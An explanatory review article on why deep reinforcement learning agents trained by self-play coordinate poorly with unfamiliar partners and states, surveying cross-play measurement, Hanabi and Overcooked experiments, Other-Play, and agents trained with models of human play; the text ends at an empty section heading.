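# How standard deep reinforcement learning agents fail with unfamiliar states and partners in cooperative games

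## What the claim says and how it is tested

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. Researchers often use it to train teams for common-payoff games, which are cooperative games where every player receives the same reward. This usually produces a pair of agents that play very well together, but the score often collapses when one of them gets a new partner or the game starts from an arrangement that never came up in training.

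*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) already called this claim "canonical wisdom", and the problem persists. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) starts from much the same observation, that agents trained only with copies of themselves settle on specialised, arbitrary habits that work well within the pair but fail with anyone else.

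The claim describes a tendency that has exceptions. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from separate training runs did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves, for every pair of cities the researchers tried. So whether agents fail with unfamiliar partners depends on the game as well as the training method.

The claim also treats two kinds of failure as one. An agent can fail in an unfamiliar state, meaning the full arrangement of the game at one moment: where the players stand, what they are carrying, and what lies on the counters. It can also fail with an unfamiliar partner, whose way of playing calls for a different response. Knott and colleagues separate the two by asking whether the right move depends on who the partner is. Picking up a useful plate left on a counter is right with any partner, so an agent that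 ignores it is failing to handle the state. If the partner insists on delivering the soup it is holding, the agent should step aside, and staying put is a failure to adapt to the partner. This distinction is hard to maintain in an actual game because playing with a new partner is also the quickest way to reach new states.

### How the agents learn

A policy is the rule an agent plays by. For each state, it assigns a probability to each available action, and in deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes those probabilities. The reward is the number of points earned at each step. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward over a game.

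The algorithm behind most of the experiments on this subject is Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO plays a batch of games with the current policy, makes several passes over that batch to improve the policy, then throws the batch away and plays a new one. For each action in the batch, the algorithm estimates an advantage A, which is roughly how much better things went after that action than they usually go from that state. It also computes a ratio r, the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The quantity to maximise, averaged over the batch, is

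min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where ε is a small number such as 0.2, and "clip" cuts r off at 0.8 and 1.2. If an action went well, the algorithm gains by making it more likely, but only up to 1.2 times its old probability. If the action went badly, the algorithm gains by making it less likely, but only down to 0.8 times. This keeps any one batch from wrecking the policy. Many implementations add a bonus for entropy, meaning that the policy earns a little extra for keeping its choices random, so that it goes on exploring.

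Ordinary PPO trains the network only on experience from the current policy's own play. As the policy becomes better and more consistent, it visits a narrower set of states, and the network gets little further practice on the rest. Researchers call the share of possible states an agent met during training its state coverage. Ordinary PPO does not reward the agent for keeping state coverage high once it has found a good strategy.

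"Vanilla" deep reinforcement learning here means a standard algorithm such as PPO, with the usual settings and nothing added for robustness. The word's meaning varies between papers. Schulman and colleagues, for example, used "vanilla" for the older methods that PPO was meant to improve on. When each player in a team learns on its own with PPO, the method is called independent PPO, or IPPO.

An agent learning a cooperative game needs a partner to train with, and the easiest one to provide is a copy of itself. In self-play, the same learning process controls both players and improves their strategies together over many games. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) lists chess, Go and poker among the competitive games where self-play has produced superhuman play. The paper also introduced the term "zero-shot coordination" for cooperating well with a new partner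 without practicing together first.

### Mistakes by opponents and mistakes by partners

A Go program trained by self-play can beat humans without having played any in training. Self-play has also succeeded in StarCraft, but it has trouble with new partners in cooperative tasks. Papers in the field often draw this contrast, including *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026). Carroll, Shah and colleagues gave the best-known explanation in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), and illustrated it with two very small games. In both, the AI agent moves first and goes left or right, and then a human goes left or right.

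In the competitive version, the human wants the agent's score to be as low as possible. The agent assumes the human will reply well. Going right would then earn it 3 points, and going left looks worse, so it goes right. The human instead makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7 points.

In the cooperative version, both players try to maximize the same score. The agent plans as if the human will make the best move, which would make going left worth 8, so it goes left. The human makes a mistake here too, and the pair gets 1, the lowest score in the game.

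An agent that plans for the worst case is guaranteed a minimum score, and an opponent who plays badly can only help it score higher. An agent that relies on a partner's help has no such guarantee. The plan was worth 8 if the human did their part, but the calculation guaranteed nothing if they didn't. This argument is strongest for an agent that has found the exact worst-case strategy, which a trained network only approximates. Carroll and colleagues offered the argument as a hypothesis to test. Mixed teams of humans and AI agents had already done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, which seemed to contradict the hypothesis. Carroll and colleagues suggested that the agents in those games may have been such good individual players that their teams could win without much coordination.

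### Two good habits that do not mix

In the cooperative tree, a player makes a mistake, but pairs can also fail when neither player does. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. Two players each choose one of three actions simultaneously, only once, and both receive the number in the table.

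| | Partner picks first | Partner picks second | Partner picks third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent picks first | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent picks second | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent picks third | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The players get the highest possible score, 2, only if both always pick the first action or both always pick the second. The rules favour neither solution, since swapping the labels "first" and "second" leaves the game unchanged. A self-play run that maximises its own score will end up at one of the two, depending on chance events during that run.

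Such a choice is a convention, an arbitrary selection among equally good ways of playing that works only if both partners make it. If a player from a run that settled on the first action is paired with one from a run that settled on the second, they score −2, the lowest score in the table. In a large population where half the runs settled on each action, random pairs score 2 half the time and −2 the other half, for an average of 0. A player who always picks the third action would score 1 with any partner.

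If the partner picks the first action with probability p, the second with probability q, and the third otherwise, then picking the first action earns 2p − 2q + (1 − p − q) on average, which simplifies to 1 + p − 3q. Picking the third always earns 1. Following the convention by picking the first action is therefore better only if the partner picks it more than three times as often as the second. A copy from the same run meets that condition because its q is zero. A stranger from the mixed population, with p and q both at one half, falls far short of it.

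Hu and colleagues had made the same point earlier with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play learn to pull one of the nine, so two strangers trained this way match about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Strangers can agree only on the 0.9-point lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

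These games last a single move, so they contain no unfamiliar states, and covering more states in training would not help. They show that an agent can fail solely because its partner is unfamiliar, but they don't show whether this causes failures in longer games.

### The self-play score and the cross-play score

Researchers measure the problem by training several teams separately and then swapping players between them. The teams usually differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the randomness of a training run. When they do, the test is called inter-seed cross-play.

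Suppose training run A produces a player for the first seat, A₁, and a player for the second seat, A₂. Run B produces B₁ and B₂. Write J(x, y) for the average total reward when x takes the first seat and y the second. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, set out the standard definitions for two players:

self-play score of A = J(A₁, A₂)

cross-play score of A and B = ½ × [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ]

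self-play/cross-play gap = average self-play score − average cross-play score

The cross-play score has two terms because in some games one seat has access to things that the other lacks, so each pair has to be scored in both seating arrangements. With ten seeds, the scores fill a ten-by-ten table, with self-play scores in the ten diagonal cells and mixed-pair scores in the other 90. In the three-action game, over many runs, self-play scores average 2 and cross-play scores average 0, so the gap is 2.

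A large gap means that the players depend on something their original partners do. A small gap is harder to interpret because two agents that score nothing with anyone also have no gap, so the gap is informative only alongside the scores. Wolski and colleagues excluded 11 of their 22 versions of one training method because those versions played too poorly even with themselves. They also note that each seed in a ten-by-ten table appears in 18 of the 90 mixed cells, so the cells are not independent measurements and one odd run can drag down the average. In their own error estimates, they use each seed in only one pairing per version.

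A bigger concern is that the test pairs agents trained by the same method from different seeds, while researchers mostly care about cooperation with people and with agents built by others. Chirra and colleagues call good inter-seed cross-play necessary but not sufficient for this, because agents that cannot cooperate with other runs of their own method are unlikely to cooperate with strangers, and agents that can may still fail with humans.

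Wolski and colleagues tested one step of the extrapolation. They trained agents to play Yokai, a cooperative card game, using Hu and colleagues' Other-Play method, which randomly relabels equivalent choices during training so that arbitrary conventions stop working. They then varied programming details that two engineering teams might choose differently, such as the type of network and the learning-rate schedule. Agents scored about the same with partners from their own version (4.89 on average) as with partners from other versions (4.85). This is decent evidence for using different random seeds as an easy substitute for separate engineering teams, at least for this one method in this one game, but it does not show how the agents would do with human partners.

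### Overcooked

Most of the evidence comes from a small, simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked*, in which players control chefs who cook and serve dishes. Carroll and colleagues built it because they found no existing setting where coordination is difficult but deep reinforcement learning works well.

Two players move around a kitchen on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup earns 20 points, which both players receive. At every step, a player chooses one of six actions: up, down, left, right, do nothing, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the player is facing. For instance, interacting with a counter while holding an onion puts the onion down. Dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. Carroll and colleagues scored games of 400 steps, so 200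 points means ten soups.

Twenty points at the end of a long chain of moves gives an agent little to learn from. To speed up learning, agents also received small rewards during training for useful intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and these rewards were reduced to zero as training went on. The agent's network received a complete picture of the kitchen at every step, so hidden information cannot explain its failures. However, it had no memory of earlier moves, which makes it hard to work out what sort of partner it has.

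A floor plan is called a layout, and the game came with five.

| Layout | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Moving around a small shared space without colliding |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work so that each player does the job their position favours, for example one placing onions and the other delivering soup |
| Coordination Ring | Travelling between the bottom-left and top-right corners without blocking each other |
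| Forced Coordination | A joint plan, since neither player can serve a dish alone; collisions are not a problem |
| Counter Circuit | Finding a less obvious method, which is to pass onions across the counter to the pot and not carry them around it |

Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kitchen layout. An unfamiliar state in their experiments is therefore an unfamiliar arrangement of players and objects in the layout the agent trained on.

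### How a new partner leads to new states

One of their observations shows how hard the two failures can be to separate. Asymmetric Advantages has two pots, and the self-play agents used only the top one, while humans use both. When Carroll and colleagues paired such an agent with a human, the agent waited for the human to deliver a soup from the top pot, but the human had gone to fill the bottom one.

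That can count as a partner failure, because the agent had a habit that the human did not share. It can equally count as a state failure, because an agent that ignores the bottom pot, and trains with a copy that ignores it too, gets almost no practice in a kitchen where that pot is full of onions. With more such practice, it might have picked up a dish and served the soup without needing to understand its partner.

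Knott and colleagues proposed that once an agent has found a good way to earn reward, it has no incentive to explore other parts of the game, so it breaks down when a partner does something unexpected and takes it there. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) points out that even two agents following the same strategy can differ slightly in their movements or timing, and that this alone can put one of them in an unfamiliar state.

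Gessler and colleagues name three possible sources of a gap between self-play and cross-play scores. Some training runs turn out badly, some policies are good but brittle and fail in states they have not seen, and some pairs hold incompatible conventions, as in the three-action game. They reserve the phrase "true coordination challenge" for incompatible conventions. A cross-play score alone is not enough to identify the source, and each source needs a different remedy. Brittle agents need practice in more states. Agents with incompatible conventions need a way to settle on the same one, before or during the game, which practice in more states will not provide.

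The disagreement goes back to the original study, in which Carroll and colleagues found that agents did better with human partners if they had trained with a model of human play. They took this as evidence that learning about humans matters, but they also acknowledged another explanation. The human model behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, so it may have helped only by taking the agent through more states, not by resembling people. They thought this unlikely for two reasons. Agents trained with a population of other agents, which should have been more robust, failed in the same way. So did a planning program, which works out its moves afresh in each state and so does not depend on having seen that state in training. Still, they allowed that training on a wide enough range of states might recover most of the lost performance, and Gessler and colleagues later traced much of the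 gap on the original five layouts to insufficient coverage of states in training.

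## Swapping partners between training runs: grid games and Hanabi, 2017 to 2020

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of this problem in 2017, before the term "zero-shot coordination" existed. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, they measured how badly agents overfit to each other, adapting so closely to one partner's behaviour that they play worse with anyone else.

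Their agents moved in pairs through small grid mazes. Each agent saw 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind, so most of a large map was out of view. Each had its own network and learned independently, treating the other agent as part of its surroundings. They learned with Reactor, an algorithm that, unlike PPO, reuses old experience. The researchers noticed similar effects with DQN, an older standard algorithm.

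The agents played three games:

- In laser tag, an agent that hits the other twice with a light beam gets 1 point, and the other agent goes back to a starting point.
- In gathering, an agent gets 1 point for each apple it collects.
- In pathfind, both agents get 1 point when both have reached their destinations.

Only pathfind is a common-payoff game. In laser tag and gathering, each agent earns its own points.

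### Joint policy correlation

To measure overfitting, Lanctot and colleagues ran the same experiment several times with different seeds and put the results in what they called a joint policy correlation matrix. It has the same layout as the cross-play table in the previous section, with pairs that learned together on the diagonal. Each cell holds the two players' combined reward, averaged over 100 games. If D is the average of the diagonal cells and O the average of the rest, then

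average proportional loss = (D − O) / D

The loss is the gap between the self-play and cross-play scores as a share of the self-play score. On the smallest laser tag map, the self-play score (D) was 30.44 and the cross-play score (O) was 20.03, so the loss was 10.41 / 30.44, or 34.2%.

| Game and map | Learned together (D) | Separate runs (O) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
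| Laser tag, medium map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, large map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(The 62.5% is the published figure, although the two averages beside it work out to 60.7%.)

All the large losses come from laser tag, where the agents are partly rivals. The one common-payoff game shows almost no loss. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that gathering and pathfind don't require coordination. This seems right, because an agent in pathfind can walk to its own destination whichever route the other agent takes. So these results are good evidence that agents overfit to their training partners, but weak evidence about cooperative games.

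These results also don't show why scores fell when agents were paired with partners from other training runs. The combined score in laser tag counts tags by either agent, so a lower score means fewer tags overall. Agents from separate runs may have learned to go to different parts of the map and seldom met, or an unfamiliar partner's movements may have put them in positions they had never practised. The loss was larger on the larger maps, where each agent saw less of what was going on, which is consistent with either explanation.

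Lanctot and colleagues also tried a remedy they called deep cognitive hierarchies. Each agent trained against a mixture of policies from several levels, starting with one that moved at random. With ten levels, the losses in laser tag fell to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0% when agents also used a mixture of their own policies during play. Agents that used only their top-level policy still lost between 12% and 27%. The remedy sometimes lowered the scores of agents that had learned together. In pathfind, these pairs scored about 90 points, down from 109.

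### The rules of Hanabi

Hanabi is a much better test of cooperation. It is a card game in which two to five players share one score and cannot do well without coordinating. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed it as a standard problem for AI research and released software for training agents on it.

Players can see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and gets a point for every card on a stack, so a perfect score is 25. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

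- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a number and points out every card in one teammate's hand that matches it. This uses up one of the team's eight information tokens.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card, with or without knowing what it is. If it is the next card its colour needs, it goes on the stack. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

Losing the third life ends the game, and under the published rules the team then scores zero.

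Hanabi players have too few hints to identify every card, even though one hint can cover several cards. Bard and colleagues calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: eight from the starting tokens, 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. The team has 25 cards to play, and a player needs to know both the colour and the number to be certain of a card.

Players therefore have to ask why a teammate gave a particular hint. Suppose the team needs the red 1, and a teammate points to one card and says it is red. The hint doesn't give the number, but the teammate would have little reason to mention the card if it weren't playable. Even beginners reason like this in their first game.

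Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse. Say the white stack needs a 2 and the red stack is empty. Player A tells player C that one of C's cards is a 2, and C assumes it is the white 2. Player B, who moves before C, can see that it is the red 2 and that the team would lose a life if C played it now. B works out that A's hint only makes sense if B is holding the red 1, probably as the newest card, and plays it. C can now play the red 2, so one hint gets two cards onto the stacks. The move fails if B does not reason the way A expects.

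### What a hint for red means

Agents trained by self-play also learn to put extra meaning into hints, but the meanings can be arbitrary. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced an agent that keeps explicit estimates of what every player could be holding. When paired with a copy of itself, it averaged 24.17 points and got a perfect score in almost 60% of games. When one player hinted "red" or "yellow", the other played its newest card on the next turn more than 80% of the time. Players usually know least about their newest card, so this convention uses a single hint efficiently. The researchers estimated that about 40% of what players knew about their cards came from conventions like this, rather than from the literal content of hints and from counting cards.

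The rules treat all five colours alike, so "blue" and "green" would have worked just as well. Once a pair has settled on red and yellow, though, the team would lose points if one player switched alone, even to an equally good code, because the other would misread the new hints.

### Mixing Hanabi agents from separate runs

Bard and colleagues trained 50 separate two-player agents with a memory of earlier moves, using an actor-critic method from the same family as PPO. They took the ten best, added the best agent trained with Rainbow, an algorithm that estimates the value of each available action, and ran every pairing for 1,000 games. Agents scored 20 or more with copies of themselves but much less with other partners, and some scored close to zero with everyone else. The same thing happened in four-player games, where one agent joined three copies of another.

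Every agent in the test played well with its own copies, so bad training runs cannot explain the failures. But the scoring rule does make them look worse than they were. A team that plays 15 cards correctly and then loses its third life scores zero, and agents lose lives by misreading hints. Bard and colleagues say that this rule matters much more in mixed teams than in self-play.

They also looked at what hints meant to different agents. One agent used colour hints to tell its partner that it could probably discard its fourth card. Another used the colour to tell its partner which card to play. When the first agent is paired with the second, its hint to discard leads the second to play a card.

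A program that was never trained can also fail with an unfamiliar partner. SmartBot, a hand-written Hanabi program, averages about 23 points when paired with itself. It infers its own cards by assuming that its partner follows the same rules. When Bard and colleagues paired it with their actor-critic agents, it crashed because those agents made moves that its rules treated as impossible. Simple fixes stopped the crashes, but the pair still scored zero.

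The Rainbow agents were an exception, because separate runs learned nearly identical strategies, mostly using number hints to signal that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suggest that this happened because Rainbow remembered only the last action, which leaves fewer possible strategies, and because its runs may all have started learning from much the same value estimates. A test that only swapped seeds would probably have made Rainbow look like a good partner, but it did badly with the actor-critic agents. Inter-seed cross-play, though necessary, is therefore not a sufficient test of whether an agent can work with unfamiliar partners.

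### How Other-Play removes arbitrary choices

Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a game's symmetries to relabel it during training, so that agents gain nothing from making arbitrary choices.

A symmetry is a way of relabelling a game that leaves the game itself unchanged. Imagine a robot in a square room with its goal in the middle. If the room is mirrored from left to right and the "left" and "right" actions swap places, the robot faces exactly the same problem. Formally, a relabelling φ is a symmetry if, for every state s, action a and next state s′,

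P( φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a) ) = P( s′ | s, a )

where P is the probability that the action leads to the next state. The rewards and what each player observes must match in the same way. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the colours. Any reordering of the five colours gives the same game, and there are 120 possible orders.

A policy can be relabelled too. If players using policy π hint "red" to mean "play your newest card", and φ swaps red with blue, then players using φ(π) hint "blue" to mean the same thing. Both policies get the same score in self-play, but a player using π and a player using φ(π) will misunderstand each other.

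Ordinary self-play looks for the policy with the highest J(π₁, π₂), the score of its two players together. Other-Play looks for the policy with the highest average of

J( π₁, φ(π₂) )

over all the symmetries φ. In other words, the agent has to do well with a partner who plays the same way but may have made the arbitrary choices differently. In practice, training works like this:

1. At the start of each game, the program draws a random reordering of the colours for each player separately.
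2. Each player sees the cards and hints through its own reordering, and the program translates its actions back into the real game.
3. The players receive the usual reward, and the usual learning algorithm updates the network.

One player's "red" may reach the other as "green" in one game and "white" in the next. A rule such as "red means play the newest card" then works only by luck, so agents learn not to use it, while rules that treat every colour alike still work.

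With Other-Play, always picking the first action in the three-action game from the previous section averages 0 even in training, so agents learn to pick the third action, which always earns 1. For the same reason, they pick the 0.9-point lever in the ten-lever game.

### Other-Play's scores in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder, or SAD, which was then the best reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. They also tested an existing add-on that trains the network to predict whether each of the agent's cards is playable, discardable or unknown. They trained 12 agents for each combination, using four network designs with three seeds each, and ran 10,000 games for every pairing.

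| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The plain SAD agents are the clearest case in this early work of agents that play well with their own copies but badly with each other. Each averaged about 24 points out of 25 with its own copy, but they averaged only 2.5 with each other. In one pairing, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner had learned to read that hint as "play your second card".

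This failure comes from an unfamiliar partner rather than an unfamiliar state. A Hanabi player cannot learn what a stranger means by "red" by practicing with different hands of cards, because the meaning depends on the stranger.

Other-Play's results suggest that conventions caused most of the lost points, though some may come from unfamiliar states that a pair reached after a misread hint. Hanabi decks are shuffled anyway, so relabelling the colours adds few new arrangements of cards, yet it raised cross-play scores by almost 13 points and barely changed self-play scores. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two causes, because relabelling also gives agents practice with hints that an ordinary training partner would never have sent.

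The score of 2.52 also can't be attributed to seed alone, because the 12 agents differed in network design too, and design seems to matter a lot here. With Other-Play, agents with the simplest network cooperated almost perfectly, and scores fell as the networks became more complicated. An earlier self-play agent, which Hu and colleagues picked for its good cross-play, scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in seed.

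Card prediction alone raised cross-play scores more than Other-Play alone did, without using any symmetries. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards. Training can therefore weaken arbitrary conventions without relabelling, although combining the two methods gave the best result.

A good cross-play score can also hide incompatible conventions. Hu and colleagues trained two separate groups of four agents, with the members of each group learning to play with one another. Agents from different groups averaged about 20 points together, but only because they rarely used colour hints, which had quite different meanings in the two groups.

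### Other-Play with human partners

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order, without being told anything about either.

People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and in 85% with the self-play agent. The averages include points earned before a team lost its last life, so both would be lower under the published rules. To allow for lucky and unlucky decks, the researchers used each deck once with each agent, with different people. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three.

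The difference is large for such a small test and is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). Relabelling may not account for all of it, because the self-play agent came from an earlier project with a different training set-up. That agent had scored 20.99 with partners from other seeds, but it scored less than half of that with people.

### The need to know the symmetries

Other-Play works only if someone supplies the game's symmetries before training starts. This is easy in Hanabi, where the colours are obviously interchangeable, but much harder in a game whose symmetries nobody has listed. Hu and colleagues left finding symmetries automatically to future work. Forkel and colleagues call the need to supply them the method's big drawback, and add that an existing algorithm for learning symmetries finds only approximate ones and may miss some.

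Reordering the colours also removes only conventions that depend on telling colours apart. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Reordering the colours doesn't affect that rule, and a new partner would have no way to guess it.

In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) disproved Hu and colleagues' claim that Other-Play was the best method that independent designers could agree on in advance. A game can have several policies that are equally good by Other-Play's own measure but incompatible with each other, and Other-Play doesn't reliably pick the same one. Treutlein and colleagues added a tie-breaking rule and proved that the new version was optimal for their formal statement of the problem. But the purpose of zero-shot coordination was to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, so they concluded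 that the formal statement didn't fully capture the problem researchers wanted to solve.

Later work produced compatible Hanabi agents without a list of symmetries. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) compared two self-play agents. The standard one, R2D2, did much worse with partners from other seeds than with itself. R3D2, which represents the game differently, did about as well with them as with itself, although the test covered only three seeds per method. The size of the entropy bonus in training also matters. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), IPPO agents with a very small bonus lost much of their Hanabi score when they switched partners. Forkel and colleagues nearly closed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in two-player games just by making the bonus larger.

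## Overcooked with a human model and with people, 2019

Both players in Overcooked can see the whole kitchen, and there are no hints to misread. Carroll and colleagues used the game in 2019 to test their predictions that agents trained only with other agents would do badly with people, and that training with an imitation of a person would help. They tested first in simulation, with a computer model in place of the person, and then with 60 people.

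### A training partner copied from human play

The agents practised for millions of steps, far more than any person would play. Carroll and colleagues therefore needed a program that played roughly like a person. They trained one by behaviour cloning, in which a model learns to copy recorded human actions.

The researchers recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and recorded pairs playing each layout for about 1,200 steps. They discarded games that ended early or scored below roughly what one person could earn alone. This left 16 games in Cramped Room, 17 in Asymmetric Advantages, 16 in Coordination Ring, 12 in Forced Coordination and 15 in Counter Circuit.

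The model is a small neural network that takes a description of the kitchen and gives a probability for each of the six actions. Training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = average of −log( probability given to the action the person took )

so a confident wrong guess costs the most. A dozen or so games is very little data for a neural network. To help the model cope with situations missing from the recordings, Carroll and colleagues described the kitchen to it with 64 hand-picked numbers, such as the position of the nearest onion relative to the player.

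The researchers split each layout's games into two halves and trained a separate model on each half. One model was a training partner for agents, and the other, the proxy human, stood in for a person in the tests. If the same model had been used for both, the tests would have shown only that an agent can play with the partner it trained with.

The cloned humans sometimes repeated the same useless action, such as walking into each other, so Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a clone move at random after three steps in the same place. Most clones played about as well as an average person in the first three layouts, but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

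Later researchers found more problems with the recordings of human play and the clones trained on them. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that 58% of the recorded human actions are "do nothing", possibly because the game ran too fast for people to react, and that the clones stand still most of the time. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared clones with people by the share of soups each player delivered and the share of onions each put in the pots, and found that the clones did not cover the full range of what people did. Researchers still use the recordings, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trained its proxy humans on them.

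### Training an agent with the clone

Carroll and colleagues trained what can be called the human-aware agent by having the clone control one player and training the other with PPO. Because the clone did not learn, it was part of the environment for the agent. The aim was a best response, the policy that gets the highest reward with a given partner. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) call this method "behavioral cloning play" in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*.

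An agent trained with the clone from the start usually never learned to play well and left the clone to earn the points alone. In four layouts, Carroll and colleagues therefore started with self-play, where the agent plays with a copy of itself, and gradually replaced the copy with the clone. They used the clone from the start in Forced Coordination, where neither player can earn points alone.

They compared the human-aware agent with several others:

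- The self-play agent trained with PPO and a copy of itself. It had the same type of network and the same entropy bonus as the human-aware agent, so neither of these explains the difference between them.
- Population-based training used three PPO agents. Each agent trained with the others, and from time to time a copy of the best one, with slightly altered settings, replaced the worst.
- The joint planner did not learn at all. It calculated a near-optimal plan for both players, took the first step, looked at what its partner had done and calculated a new plan.
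- The imitation agent was the clone itself, playing as the proxy human's partner.

### Why a low score needs a gold standard

Carroll and colleagues paired each trained agent with the proxy human for 100 games of 400 steps, and repeated the training with five seeds. The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with themselves but far worse with the proxy human, where they struggled to match even the imitation agent.

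Those results alone don't show that the agents coordinated badly. The proxy human is slower and clumsier than a self-play agent, so any team that includes it will probably deliver fewer soups. To find out how many soups such a team could deliver, Carroll and colleagues trained another PPO agent with the proxy human as its partner and called its score the "gold standard".

Write S for the self-play agent, H for the proxy human, G for the gold-standard agent and J for the team's score. The drop in score then splits into two parts:

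J(S, S) − J(S, H) = [ J(S, S) − J(G, H) ] + [ J(G, H) − J(S, H) ]

The first bracket is roughly the number of points lost because the partner is weaker. The second is the number lost because the self-play agent plays the wrong way with that partner. Suppose the self-play agent scores 200 with its copy and 100 with the proxy human, and the gold standard is 160. Of the 100 points lost, 40 are due to the proxy human's limitations, and a better-suited agent could have earned the other 60.

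The gold standard was lower than the self-play agents' scores with themselves, so the proxy human's weakness mattered. But the self-play agents still scored well below the gold standard when paired with the proxy human. The human-aware agent came closer, and Carroll and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to differences between the clone it trained with and the proxy human.

In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, however, the self-play agent scored higher with the proxy human than with its own copy, so a self-play score is not always the highest an agent can get. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the other player's job in that kitchen is hard to learn by reinforcement learning, so the proxy human, though clumsy, did it better than the copy.

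The simulation probably overstates how well the human-aware agent would play with people. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's training partner and the proxy human were probably more like each other than either was like a real person, because both came from the same pool of recordings and used the same type of network.

### Later scores for the same training methods

*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) tested self-play and population-based training again on the five layouts and compared them with a new method, COLE, which gives an agent extra practice with partners it coordinates with badly. The first three columns of scores below are averages with partners trained by the other methods in the study. The last column is COLE's average with the same kind of proxy human as in the 2019 study.

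| Layout | Self-play, with other agents | Population-based, with other agents | COLE, with other agents | COLE, with the proxy human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 165.67 | 209.83 | 212.80 | 146.00 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 108.17 | 161.50 | 178.80 | 148.80 |
| Coordination Ring | 133.33 | 158.83 | 166.32 | 128.80 |
| Forced Coordination | 61.50 | 70.33 | 86.40 | 46.40 |
| Counter Circuit | 65.67 | 64.00 | 105.84 | 82.00 |

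The self-play agents did worse than COLE in every layout, by 20% in Coordination Ring and almost 40% in Asymmetric Advantages. But they still delivered three to eight soups a game with unfamiliar partners, whereas self-play agents in Hanabi often scored close to zero.

The scores also depend on where a player starts. With the proxy human in Asymmetric Advantages, all the older methods earned only about a third as much from the left side as from the right, so an average over both sides hides a large failure on the left. Comparing these scores with those in other papers is risky because the game's rules changed between software versions. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* describes one version that lets players start cooking a soup before all the ingredients are in, which wastes the soup and makes the game much harder to learn.

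### What happened to the planners

The joint planner needed so much computation that Carroll and colleagues could test it in only two layouts. It scored higher with itself than the trained agents did with themselves, but its score dropped sharply with the proxy human. Much of the drop seemed to occur because it planned for a partner that moved as efficiently as possible, and the proxy human was much slower.

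A second planner, which took its partner's behaviour into account, did much better than the joint planner when it planned with an exact copy of the proxy human. When it planned with the clone instead, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. To keep the calculations manageable, the researchers had made both the planner and the human models always choose their most likely action, so no random action could break the loop.

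A rough model of how a partner plays is therefore not always better than assuming that the partner plays perfectly. It helped the human-aware PPO agent, but the planner needed an exact model to benefit.

### Games with 60 people

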